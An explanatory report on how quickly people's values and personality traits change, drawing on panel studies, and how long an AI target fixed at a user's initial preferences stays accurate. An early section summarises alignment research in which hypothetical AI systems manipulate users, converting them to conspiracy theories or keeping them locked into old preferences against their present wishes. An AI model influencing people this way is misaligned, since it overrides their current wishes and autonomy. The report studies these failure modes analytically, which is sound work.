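# How fast human preferences and values change, and how long an AI target fixed at the start stays accurate

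## What it means for a fixed target to go out of date

Ruth, a hypothetical user, set up an AI assistant at thirty-one to run her calendar, sort her job offers and plan her spending. She told it to put achievement at work first, security second, and independence (deciding for herself how to spend her days) last. Ten years later, the assistant still uses that ranking. It accepts evening work calls and ranks a promotion in another city above a four-day week. The assistant is working properly and following her instructions exactly, but Ruth would now choose the four-day week.

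AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on what people want, has mostly treated those wants as constant, while psychologists, economists and doctors have spent decades measuring how fast they change. A *fixed target* is an objective that scores an AI's conduct at every later time by the preferences a person held at the start. How long it stays accurate depends on how fast the person changes and how much inaccuracy she will tolerate. A fixed target is a *fair proxy* for as long as it ranks the available options nearly as she would rank them now, and testing this requires a number for how close the two rankings must be.

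*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can end up with a fixed target. Developers may choose one set of values or desired behaviours and keep to it, or a personalised assistant may treat the preferences it has inferred from its user so far as its target, as in Ruth's case.

### A model in which the reward changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest formal treatment of the problem. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The system looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected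 total reward. The reward function never changes, which works for a game with a score but fits people rather badly, because their preferences change.

Their replacement, the dynamic-reward MDP, adds a variable θ for everything in a person's mind that affects how she evaluates a step, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R(θ; s, a, s′), where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. Under the transition rule, the next state and the next θ both depend on the present state, the present θ and the AI's action. One person can therefore score the same action differently in different years, and the AI can change how she scores it.

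With a single reward function, "maximise the total" is a complete instruction. With several, somebody has to decide which θ scores which step. Two of the candidates are:

- real-time reward: Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the person scores each step as she is at that step;
- initial reward: Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the person as she was at the start scores every step.

The initial-reward objective expresses the fixed target mathematically. It scores every step by the preferences the person had on the first day, even a step taken forty years later. Developers commonly train AI systems by first learning a model of what a person wants and then training the system against that model. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can amount to using the initial-reward objective.

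One argument for fixing the target at the start is that a system that isn't rewarded according to the person's later opinions seems to have no reason to tamper with them. In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores being shown them at −100, but once they have converted him, he scores it at +100 each time. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward does best by converting him, while a system that scores everything by the unconverted Bob's preferences doesn't show him the theories.

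If the same example starts with Bob already converted, however, the fixed target keeps him that way. If he drifts back to his old self, the best policy under that target is to convert him again, against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also show that a fixed target does not remove the AI's reason to change people. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a burning ambition to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that optimizes for his first ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step at −10. With the right numbers, the harm as judged by the person's later preferences can be arbitrarily large.

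These toy cases prove that a fixed target can fail badly, but not how often it does. That depends on how far and how fast real people move from their own θ₀. The obvious remedy is to ask people again now and then. This would probably work for Ruth, but it might not for Bob, because the converted Bob would ask to stay converted.

A mismatch between a fixed target and a person's current preferences also doesn't settle which is right. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant, for the sake of her health, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later wants a burger. Her old preference is out of date, but she gave the instruction so that it would outlast her change of mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or leads the AI to do almost nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026)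 concludes that alignment stays underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. That is a moral decision, though people can measure how far the preferences have moved.

### Bad measurement, changed people, changed circumstances

When Ruth's list and Ruth's present choices disagree, the fault may lie in any of three places, and each calls for a different repair.

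A fixed target may have been wrong from the start rather than gone out of date. For example, someone ranking her priorities at the end of a long day may put independence last because she is tired of the form. Researchers can see how often answers vary like this by repeating a question within a short time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in several sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people switched their answer 6 to 20% of the time, more often for the harder pairs. Some seemed to have settled on a simpler rule over time, while others varied with no visible pattern. Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they concede that a record of choices is a poor way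 to tell the two apart.

Or Ruth herself has changed. Even when she is rested and asked carefully, with the same job and income, she gives a new ranking, because she has learned from a decade of evening calls what the next promotion is worth to her. AI tests have begun to include this case. *HorizonBench* (2026) spreads conversations with generated users over a simulated six months, has life events change some of their preferences, and uses the originally stated preference as a distractor.

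The remaining possibility is that only her circumstances have changed. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who enjoys cycling to work and asks for advice on gear. Months later he mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. He likes cycling as much as ever, but a cycle route is the wrong suggestion while his leg heals. The best model they tested answered 55.2% of questions correctly across 400 conflicts in which a new remark implicitly invalidates an old one. Some of these conflicts involve other changes, such as moving to another city, so the score measures how well models keep up with facts of all sorts. The models date from early 2026 or before.

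The broken leg is a different problem because, in the formal model, a reward function takes the state of the world as an input. A complete record of the cyclist's values on the first day would already include how he would feel about cycling with a broken leg, so nobody would need to update it. Actual targets are short lists and standing orders written for the circumstances of the day. The more concrete the order ("book me cycle routes"), the sooner it goes out of date, even when the wish behind it (a pleasant way to get to work) has not changed.

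In practice, it is hard to separate a change in values from a change in beliefs or circumstances. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time as whatever a good learning method would infer from her at that time, so a new belief, a bad mood or a large meal can all register as a changed reward. They think such things should generally not count, but doubt that anyone can remove their effects completely. Questionnaires have the same problem. If Ruth loses her savings and then rates security higher, her values may have changed, or she may have the same values and less money, and the rating would be the same in both cases.

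### Four measures of change

There are at least four ways to measure how much people change, and they can give different answers. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* (Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung, 2022) reports all four for one group of students. The differences are easier to see in a made-up table, in which Ruth, Paul and Nadia each rate three values from 0 to 10 and do so again ten years later. The correlations compare rank orders, where 1 means the same order both times, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a complete reversal.

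| | Security | Achievement | Independence | Profile stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 → 6 | 5 → 3 | 3 → 7 | −1.0 |
| Paul | 6 → 8 | 7 → 5 | 5 → 3 | 0.5 |
| Nadia | 2 → 4 | 9 → 7 | 7 → 5 | 1.0 |
| Group average | 4 → 6 | 7 → 5 | 5 → 5 | |
| Rank-order stability | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | |

*Mean-level change* is the change in the group's average score. Here the average rises by two points for security, falls by two for achievement and stays at 5 for independence. *Individual change* is the change in one person's score. On independence, Ruth's score rises by four while Paul's and Nadia's each fall by two. A survey that published only averages would show independence as the only value that didn't change, even though everyone's score on it did.

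Averages can hide individual changes in real data too, though the changes cancel less neatly. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* followed Spanish adolescents from age 12 to 15 and counted those whose scores had moved by more than measurement error would plausibly explain. On neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and low mood, 12.4% had gone down and 9.8% had gone up, so the changes mostly cancelled in the average. On conscientiousness, 32.9% had gone down and 1.7% had gone up, so they did not cancel. Nguyen and colleagues questioned 259 American students up to four times over a year and a half. They found little change in the averages, but individual students changed in different ways, and both their rank order and their profiles shifted more than the averages did.

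*Rank-order stability* is the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another on one trait or value. Researchers express it as a *retest correlation*, the correlation between scores on the same measure from the same people at two times. In the table, it depends on the scores within a single column. Everyone's security score rose by the same amount, so Paul still has the highest score, Nadia still has the lowest, and the correlation is 1.0.

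*Profile stability* is how far one person's ordering of several values stays the same, measured as a correlation within that person. For example, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) correlated each person's ranking of nine values with the same person's ranking twelve years later. *Stick to your role!*, a paper on the values that language models express, illustrates how this differs from rank-order stability. Rank-order stability concerns whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, while profile stability concerns whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence.

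Paul's priorities reversed even though security and achievement both have perfect rank-order stability. At the start he put achievement above security, and ten years later he puts security above achievement, as Ruth does. An assistant that still uses his old priorities will get the trade-off between the two wrong, and the retest correlation for either value would not have revealed the change.

Scores can also change while priorities stay the same. Someone who rates everything two points higher than before would still make the same choices. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues separate the overall height of a profile from its shape, and the shape is what matters for an AI target.

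### Measurement error, and how to allow for it

Every score in such a table contains some error. Classical test theory, the framework behind most psychological questionnaires, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. *Reliability* is the share of the differences in measured scores that is not random error:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

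At a reliability of 0.7, noise makes up 30% of the spread between people. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, derives what this does to a retest. Provided the errors on the two occasions have nothing to do with each other, and the spread of scores stays the same,

retest correlation = true stability × reliability

A retest correlation of 0.5 can reflect measurement error, real change, or a mix of the two. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.5, true stability is 1 and people have kept their positions relative to one another. If the questionnaire is perfectly reliable, the whole shortfall from 1 is real change. In that case, if scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs of people are in the same order both times. The correlation does not mean that half the people changed, or that each person half changed.

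The true stability is the observed correlation divided by the reliability. With an observed correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.7, the *corrected stability* is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, which implies a good deal less change than the raw correlation does.

Charles Spearman introduced corrections of this kind, and Rimehaug, Wallander and Berg-Nielsen (2011), in *Group and individual stability of three parenting dimensions*, go over the criticism they have drawn. One complaint concerns errors that are not independent. A person who takes "independence" to mean living alone will misread the question in the same way ten years later, and this makes her look steadier than she is. Groh's equation then gains a second term, the correlation between the errors multiplied by the share of the variance that is error. Put in a true stability of 0.6, a reliability of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.3:

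0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

Dividing 0.51 by 0.7 gives 0.73, well above the original 0.6. The correction is too large, so it makes an old target look more up to date than it is.

The other objection is that the reliability estimate may be wrong. Researchers often estimate reliability by repeating the test after a short interval, assuming that nobody has truly changed in between. If some people have, the estimate comes out too low and the corrected stability too high. Overestimating reliability makes the corrected stability too low. For intervals of many years, a single division is too crude, so personality researchers fit a model with three parameters instead.

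Even after correction, a correlation still describes a group. Rimehaug and colleagues asked 150 Norwegian parents twice, nine months apart, how they treated their children. Warmth was the steadiest of the three qualities measured, and most of its instability came from a minority of the parents. The correlation can't show whether Ruth belongs to such a minority, which someone deciding whether to trust her old list would want to know.

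### Which measure fits a target for one person

An assistant acting for one person has to weigh that person's values against each other. The most relevant measure for a fixed target is therefore profile stability, or whether the person's values keep the same relative importance over time. But most studies report rank-order stability, which compares people with each other, such as whether Ruth still cares more about security than Paul does. Nguyen and colleagues call profile change the least investigated of the four types.

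Rank-order correlation, the more commonly reported measure, still gives some information about the rarely reported one, the match between a person's old and new value profiles. If every score is expressed as its distance from the group's average on that value at that time, in standard deviations, then the average rank-order correlation across values and the average profile match across people are computed from the same products, added up in a different order. The two averages are usually close. Neither includes changes that the whole group shares. If a whole population comes to value security more, every member's old target becomes inaccurate, but rank-order correlations don't show it, which is what went wrong in Paul's case.

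Preferences that most people share also raise the ordinary profile correlation. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* explains that personality researchers divide a profile into a normative part, which it shares with the average person's, and a distinctive part, which is how far the person is above or below the average on each trait. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, people rated what they wanted in a partner and rated it again 13 years later. The two profiles correlated at 0.73, and at 0.53 after the ordering that most people share was removed. For a target fixed 13 years ago, 0.73 is closer to how well it would still rank the options. The 0.53 figure is closer to how much of its personal information has survived, since a designer could have taken the rest from a population average.

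## Basic values followed for twelve years in the Netherlands

Ruth's priorities roughly match entries on a list of basic values that Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992 and that most psychologists who study values now use. Schwartz proposed that people everywhere hold the same basic values, because everyone has the same basic needs, but differ in how much importance they give each one. A value in this sense is a broad goal that guides choices in many situations, such as being safe, rather than a specific want, such as a burglar alarm.

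| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation (excitement and novelty), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Conservation | security (safety and order), conformity (keeping to what others expect), tradition (respect for custom) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (personal success), power (control over people and resources) |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (care for the people close to one), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

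Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides of the circle, such as stimulation and security, conflict. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The structure of intraindividual value change*, followed people in four studies and found that compatible values tend to rise or fall together, while conflicting ones tend to move in opposite directions. This matters for a fixed target because someone who comes to care more about security will often care less about stimulation, and the gap between the two then changes by more than either score does.

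*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes Schwartz's two questionnaires. In one, respondents rate 57 terms from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the other, they read descriptions of imaginary people, such as a woman who wants to be very successful and hopes others will notice, and say how much they resemble each one. Because some people rate nearly everything as important, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's scores. The adjusted scores measure how important each value is to that person relative to the others, which is what an assistant needs to know to make trade-offs.

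### Seven waves, nine values

The LISS panel provides one of the few long records of values in adults of all ages. Its organisers drew members at random from the Dutch population register and survey them online every month. Of the 6,700 people who rated their values in 2008, Leijen and colleagues studied the 1,599 who did so in each of seven waves between 2008 and 2020. These participants were 16 to 84 years old at the start and, on average, about four years older and slightly better educated than the full 6,700. People who answer every survey for twelve years may also lead steadier lives than those who drop out, in which case the results understate change.

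The panel uses an older questionnaire by Milton Rokeach instead of either of Schwartz's. Its items include "an exciting life" and "family security", and Leijen and colleagues had to sort them into Schwartz's categories. They obtained nine of Schwartz's values, all but tradition. Two of the nine are measured by a single item each, stimulation by "an exciting life" and power by "social recognition". Other researchers have sorted the same items differently, and *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (2025) is entirely about how to sort them.

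The average retest correlation across the nine values was 0.53 from 2008 to 2009 and 0.44 from 2008 to 2020. Self-direction had the highest twelve-year correlation (0.48) and power the lowest (0.38).

Profile stability over the same twelve years averaged 0.61, with a median of 0.70. A quarter of the panel scored above 0.84, and another quarter below 0.47. A few people's rankings almost exactly reversed (the lowest correlation was −0.97), though misreading the scale on one occasion would produce the same result.

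### How much of the shortfall is noise

The average correlation between consecutive waves was about the same whether they were one, two or three years apart. It was 0.53 and 0.55 over gaps of one year, 0.53 and 0.54 over gaps of two, and 0.53 both times over gaps of three. If the whole shortfall from 1 were real change, and people went on changing at the same rate, the correlation would fall from 0.53 after one year to 0.28 after two and almost to zero by the twelfth, and a fixed target would soon be inaccurate. Instead, most of the shortfall appeared within the first year, and it then stopped growing, as it would if it came from measurement error or from passing moods and preoccupations.

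Imperfect reliability lowers both correlations by the same factor, provided it stays the same over time. Dividing the twelve-year correlation by the one-year correlation therefore cancels it and leaves an estimate of how stable the underlying values were over the eleven years in between:

0.441 ÷ 0.532 = 0.83

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.83 means that in about four in five randomly chosen pairs of people, the person who scored higher on a value at first also scored higher later. The raw correlation of 0.44 would imply fewer than two in three.

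A second calculation uses the growth curves that Leijen and colleagues fitted to all seven waves. The model gives each person a straight line, with a starting level and a yearly slope, and treats the scatter around the line as noise. Let V be the variance of the starting levels, S the variance of the slopes and C the covariance between the two. The correlation between people's true scores at the start and after t years is then

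(V + tC) ÷ √(V(V + 2tC + t²S))

For power, V is 0.443, S is 0.0017 and C is −0.003. After twelve years, the numerator is 0.407 and the denominator is 0.522, which gives 0.78. The last two columns of the table are this report's calculations from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Value | 2008–2009 | 2008–2020 | Ratio of the two | From growth curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
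| Universalism | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Self-direction | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Stimulation | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Hedonism | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Achievement | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Power | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Security | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Conformity | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two averages agree more closely than expected, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both use the same people's answers. The growth curves also assume that everyone changes in a straight line, so someone who moved towards achievement in 2011 and back again by 2017 counts as steady with some noise. The variances are what remains after the model accounts for gender, education, age and generation, so they leave out change shared by a whole generation. The paper also prints most of the slope variances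 to a single digit, and this rounding alone can move a result by about 0.02.

The bigger question is what to count as noise. Both calculations treat anything that comes and goes within a year as noise. Some of that is careless ticking, but some may be a real preoccupation, such as with money during a bad winter. A reliability estimate from a single day separates the two a little better. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items for one value agree with each other, averaged 0.69 for the seven values with more than one item. Dividing their twelve-year correlations by that gives about 0.64 instead of 0.83. Alpha probably overstates reliability here, because items also agree when a person likes ticking high numbers. Still, another of Schwartz's studies found a retest correlation of 0.75 after six weeks, and if that figure applied to the Dutch questionnaire, twelve-year stability would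 be about 0.59.

The stability of basic values over twelve years lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.83. The low end doesn't mean that a target ages faster. On those assumptions, a target loses a good part of its accuracy in the first year, because it recorded a temporary state, and very little afterwards. Ruth could avoid much of that loss by answering the questions several times over her first few months and having the assistant average her answers.

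### Checks from other panels

Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, also used the LISS panel, but with fewer restrictions. They included all 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who had rated their values at least once, and ended in 2019 to exclude the pandemic. They grouped the items into seven values, with "social recognition" under achievement. They report that about half of the variation in scores lies within individuals and describe it as value change, but that half also contains all the noise. People's individual trends over time accounted for only about 1 to 2% of the total variance. That share would be larger if everyone had stayed for the full eleven years (the average person answered about three times).

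They publish the quantities needed for the growth-curve formula, which gives an average true-score stability of 0.81 over eleven years, ranging from 0.75 for hedonism to 0.89 for conformity. This is again this report's own calculation from the same panel, but it uses data from nearly seven times as many people and doesn't require them to have answered every wave.

Smallenbroek and colleagues followed two groups of Germans born between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s. One was a representative sample of 7,833 people, surveyed at intervals between 1990 and 2016, though only 22% of them supplied answers across the whole period. The correlation between earlier and later answers, averaged across the four groups of values, was 0.54 over the three years from 1992 to 1995 and 0.45 over the nine years from 1995 to 2004. The ratio of the nine-year correlation to the three-year one is 0.82, for six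 further years. This is a faster rate of change than the Dutch one, at an age (about 26 to 35) when many people settle down. The questionnaire overstates the effect of settling down, since its two items for conservation were a happy partnership and having children.

The other group was 242 peace activists and sympathisers. The researchers questioned them every three and a half years from about age 28 to 46. Their scores correlated at 0.61 on average from one wave to the next, and at roughly 0.57 across all pairs of waves, which were about eight years apart on average. Here too, the correlation is well below 1 at the shortest interval and hardly falls as the interval grows. These are committed people who have answered the same survey for decades without pay, so their values may be unusually stable.

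How people answer also greatly affects the raw numbers. For *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016), Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave 270 people aged 20 to 28 the portrait questionnaire three times, four years apart. Retest correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Young adults change more than older ones in most panels, yet these scores were more stable over four years than the Dutch scores were over one. The most likely reason is better measurement, which supports treating much of the shortfall in the Dutch correlations as noise.

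Values also looked stable when other people rated them. In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, people who knew the participants rated their values twice, three years apart, and these ratings were no less stable than the self-ratings. The stability therefore doesn't depend on participants having a fixed story about themselves, though the informants may have had fixed stories about them.

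### Age, generation and the direction of change

The twelve-year averages combine younger and older people, who differ greatly. Leijen and colleagues divided their panel into four generations by year of birth. The adjusted figures are each generation's correlation divided by the whole panel's one-year figure of 0.532. This adjustment relies on the untested assumption that all four generations' answers are equally noisy.

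| Generation | Born | Mean age in 2008 | People | Retest correlation, 12 years | Adjusted | Mean profile stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1925–1945 | 68 | 285 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Baby boomers | 1946–1964 | 54 | 865 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Generation X | 1965–1979 | 37 | 343 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Millennials | 1980–1992 | 21 | 106 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Over twelve years, a target fixed at age 21 would have lost far more accuracy than one fixed at age 54. Millennials' least stable values were benevolence, achievement and self-direction, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.27 between the start and end of the period. Among baby boomers, self-direction was the most stable value, at 0.57. The sample included only 106 Millennials, so any one of their correlations could easily be off by 0.1 or more.

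In the German panel, values also changed more slowly as participants aged. The average correlation was 0.45 over two years when they were in their early twenties and 0.64 over four years when they were in their early to mid-forties. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) studied younger participants in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* and found two-year stabilities from 0.39 for hedonism to 0.77 for power, after correcting for measurement error.

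It is less clear how stable values are late in life. In the Dutch table, mean stability dips for the oldest group. Leijen and colleagues suggest that people may rethink their priorities as death comes closer, or that some of them no longer understand the questions as well. The oldest generation's median profile stability was the highest of the four (0.73), so a minority with very low scores must have pulled the mean down. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. They describe value priorities as highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values peaked at 50 and then declined.

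Average scores also changed mostly among the young. The growth-curve model implies that for a typical Millennial woman without higher education, stimulation fell by about 0.55 points on a seven-point scale over the twelve years and power by 0.43, while security rose by 0.36. Her preference for security over stimulation grew by about 0.9 points. The retest correlations hardly reflect this change because most of her generation moved the same way. In Generation X, the same gap grew by about half as much.

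Average hedonism, achievement and conformity didn't change in any generation. Leijen and colleagues conclude that achievement and conformity did not change within individuals either, but a flat average can't show that. Their slope variance for achievement implies that a typical person's score rose or fell by about 0.27 points in twelve years, compared with a standard deviation of 0.41 between people at the start. These individual changes cancelled out in the average. Achievement also has one of the lowest retest correlations of the nine values.

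People's individual trends can also vary widely around the average in the reanalysis. Universalism rose by an average of about 0.02 standard deviations a year, but the standard deviation of individual yearly trends was 0.04. If those trends follow a bell curve, about three in ten people came to care less about universalism.

Comparing people of different ages at one moment would give a misleading rate of change. Hedonism is the clearest case. No generation's average declined over time, but the generations already differed in 2008, when hedonism ranked near the top for Dutch Millennials and much lower for the oldest generation. A survey from that year alone would wrongly suggest that people lose interest in pleasure as they age. The two Dutch teams agree about hedonism but disagree about most other values, where Leijen and colleagues attribute the gap between old and young to generation, and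 Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute it to age. Eleven or twelve years of data are too few to show which team is right. For one person's target, only change within that person matters, so findings from age comparisons such as *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) can't be read as rates of change.

Values can also shift and then shift back. The German activists cared less about openness to change in their thirties than at 28, but by their mid-forties they had returned almost exactly to their earlier level. An AI target set in 1999 would have suited the average activist better in 2017 than in 2009. Having children, migrating and living through a crisis can all shift values, and many people have children in their thirties.

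### What an old ranking adds to the average person's

Over twelve years in the Dutch panel, profile stability (0.61) was well above the average retest correlation (0.44) for the same people. Most of the gap arises because people rank values in a similar order, with nearly everyone putting benevolence near the top and power near the bottom.

The newest value panel measured the size of this effect. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) questioned 465 high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18, using a refined version of Schwartz's list with 19 values. Overall profile stability averaged 0.66, and distinctive profile stability, which leaves out the ordering that students generally share, averaged 0.45. Retest correlations for single values ranged from 0.30 for freedom to choose one's own actions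 to 0.56 for obeying rules.

The two profile figures allow a rough estimate of how much a student's own answers were worth. Let s be the share of the variation within a typical profile that comes from the common ordering. If that ordering stays put,

overall stability = s + (1 − s) × distinctive stability

which makes s about 0.38. The average student's ranking would then correlate with a given student's new answers at √0.38, or about 0.62. His own answers from three years earlier managed 0.66. An assistant that had never asked him anything, and worked from the average teenager's values, would have predicted his next questionnaire almost as well.

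That comparison puts his old answers at a disadvantage, because they contain noise and an average over hundreds of students contains very little. The Dutch growth curves allow a comparison without the noise. In 2008, the variance between the nine group averages was 0.28, and the variance between people in their true levels was about 0.26 per value, so the common ordering made up roughly half of the variance in a true profile. If the personal half has a stability of 0.83, a person's present true profile would correlate at about 0.92 with their own from twelve years ago and at about 0.72 with the average person's. If passing preoccupations count as real, the 0.92 drops to about 0.8. These figures assume that the common ordering doesn't change, so they are too high for people in their twenties. They do suggest that a good part of a fixed target's error after a decade was there from the start.

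### Whether a person's strongest values last longest

An old target would be more useful if the values that matter most changed least. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, tested this with 2,875 Australian adults, who completed the same task in 2017 and 2019. Participants saw values in sets of five and picked the most and least important in each set, rather than rating them one at a time. The ordinary two-year correlation averaged 0.55 across 20 values, close to the Dutch figures.

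Lake and colleagues also calculated quantile correlations, which estimate how closely the two years' scores follow each other around a chosen point in the distribution, rather than across the whole sample. Around the 80th percentile, among people who cared about a value more than most others did, the correlation averaged 0.77, compared with roughly 0.35 around the 20th. For power over resources, the figures were 0.92 and 0.25. They suggest that people act on their strongest values more often, and that each act strengthens the value further.

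Part of the pattern may come from the scoring. Scores run from 0.25 to 4, and a value that someone picks as most important and least important equally often gets a 1. Unimportant values therefore all score between 0.25 and 1, which is only a fifth of the scale. Lake and colleagues doubt that measurement error explains the trend, and they found a similar trend when they compared these scores with ordinary ratings from the same people.

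Benevolence and security, the values that the sample as a whole ranked highest, were exceptions to the rule. They did not become steadier at high levels of importance. For being a dependable friend, the correlation was 0.50 at both the 20th and the 80th percentile and higher in between. Lake and colleagues think that social pressure keeps people acting on these values whether or not they care much about them, so acting on them does less to strengthen personal conviction.

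The percentiles also compare people with each other. Someone at the 80th percentile for power may still rank power below benevolence, as nearly everyone does. The study therefore suggests that a value is likely to last when a person holds it more strongly than others do, and to shift when she holds it less strongly. It doesn't show that a person's top-ranked value will stay on top. Ruth put independence last, although self-direction was among the most important values in the Dutch panel. So if her assistant could ask again about only one entry on her list, it should be independence.

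## Personality traits over five and six decades

The best figures on values cover twelve years, but someone who sets up an assistant at thirty-one could still be using it at eighty. The longest records of anything close to preferences are of personality traits. Psychologists define these traits as fairly lasting patterns in how a person thinks, feels and behaves across many situations. Most researchers sort them into the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion (being sociable and assertive), agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) and neuroticism.

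Traits influence what people want, but they are not preferences. If Ruth is extraverted, her assistant couldn't work out from that alone which job to recommend, though a job in a busy office would be a better guess than one done from a remote cottage. If she became much less extraverted, many of her preferences would probably change together.

Two findings about traits probably also hold for preferences. Stability falls as the interval between tests grows, and it depends on a person's age at the first test, in a pattern like the one in the Dutch values. The rates of change carry over less well, because a pattern that changed every year wouldn't count as a trait. In *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, Anusic and Schimmack (2016) estimated that factors that change account for 17% of the reliable difference between people in personality traits, but 42 to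 56% in life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood. Preferences could easily be closer to the second group, so the trait figures may well overstate how long preferences last.

### Age, and the time between tests

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 retest correlations from 152 studies. For tests taken 6.7 years apart, the average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70.

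Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, repeated the analysis with studies published since 2005, using retest data from 178,503 people and data on average scores from 242,542. They too found that stability rises steeply in early life, but in their data it hardly rises after 25, so a 55-year-old's traits would be about as stable as a 30-year-old's.

A third pattern appears in two large national panels, one of 15,465 Australians and one of 21,777 Germans. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) measured stability over intervals of four, eight and twelve years. In Australia, stability clearly rose until about age 50 and then fell. The German results were more mixed but generally supported the same shape. Changes in health accounted for the decline in stability in old age, which may explain why other researchers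 miss it. People who fall ill often stop answering surveys, and leaving them out makes old people look more stable than they are.

In all three papers, a description from someone's teens or early twenties goes out of date fastest. Researchers still disagree about whether a description from age 60 lasts as well as one from age 45, and the answer probably depends on who stays healthy.

Bleidorn and colleagues also found that narrow traits, such as tidiness, were less stable than the broad ones they belong to, such as conscientiousness. Part of that difference may be measurement noise, since narrow scales tend to have fewer questions. If the rest is real, fixed targets would probably become inaccurate sooner than broad traits change, because most instructions to an assistant are far narrower than tidiness.

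Testing the same people three times shows the effect of the interval most clearly. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, the average retest correlation was 0.675 over the first three years, 0.692 over the next three and 0.564 over all six. As with the Dutch values, the correlations are below 1 because of both noise and real change. The six-year correlation would have been about the same as the other two if noise were the only cause, and 0.47, their product, if real change were the only cause.

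Three such correlations are enough to separate the two. Replication Index, the blog of the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack (the co-author of the 2016 paper), explains a method that D. R. Heise published in 1969. Provided that reliability stays constant and each period's losses multiply with the last,

reliability = (first correlation × second correlation) ÷ correlation over the whole period

This gives 0.83 for the medical students. Dividing 0.564 by 0.83 gives a corrected stability of 0.68 over six years, a loss of about 6% a year. The three correlations come from slightly different sets of students, so the second decimal place means little.

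### Fifty years after high school

In 1960, an American study called Project Talent tested more than 440,000 high-school students. They came from 1,353 schools and made up a representative 5% of the country's high-school students, according to *Establishing the validity and reliability of the Project Talent Personality Inventory*. In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) analysed the answers of 1,795 of these students, who rated their own personalities at about 16 and again fifty years later, at about 67. They used ten scales both times, including calmness, sociability, tidiness and self-confidence.

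The average retest correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. If the true correlation is 0.31, about six in ten randomly chosen pairs of people would rank in the same order on a trait at 67 as at 16, compared with five in ten by chance.

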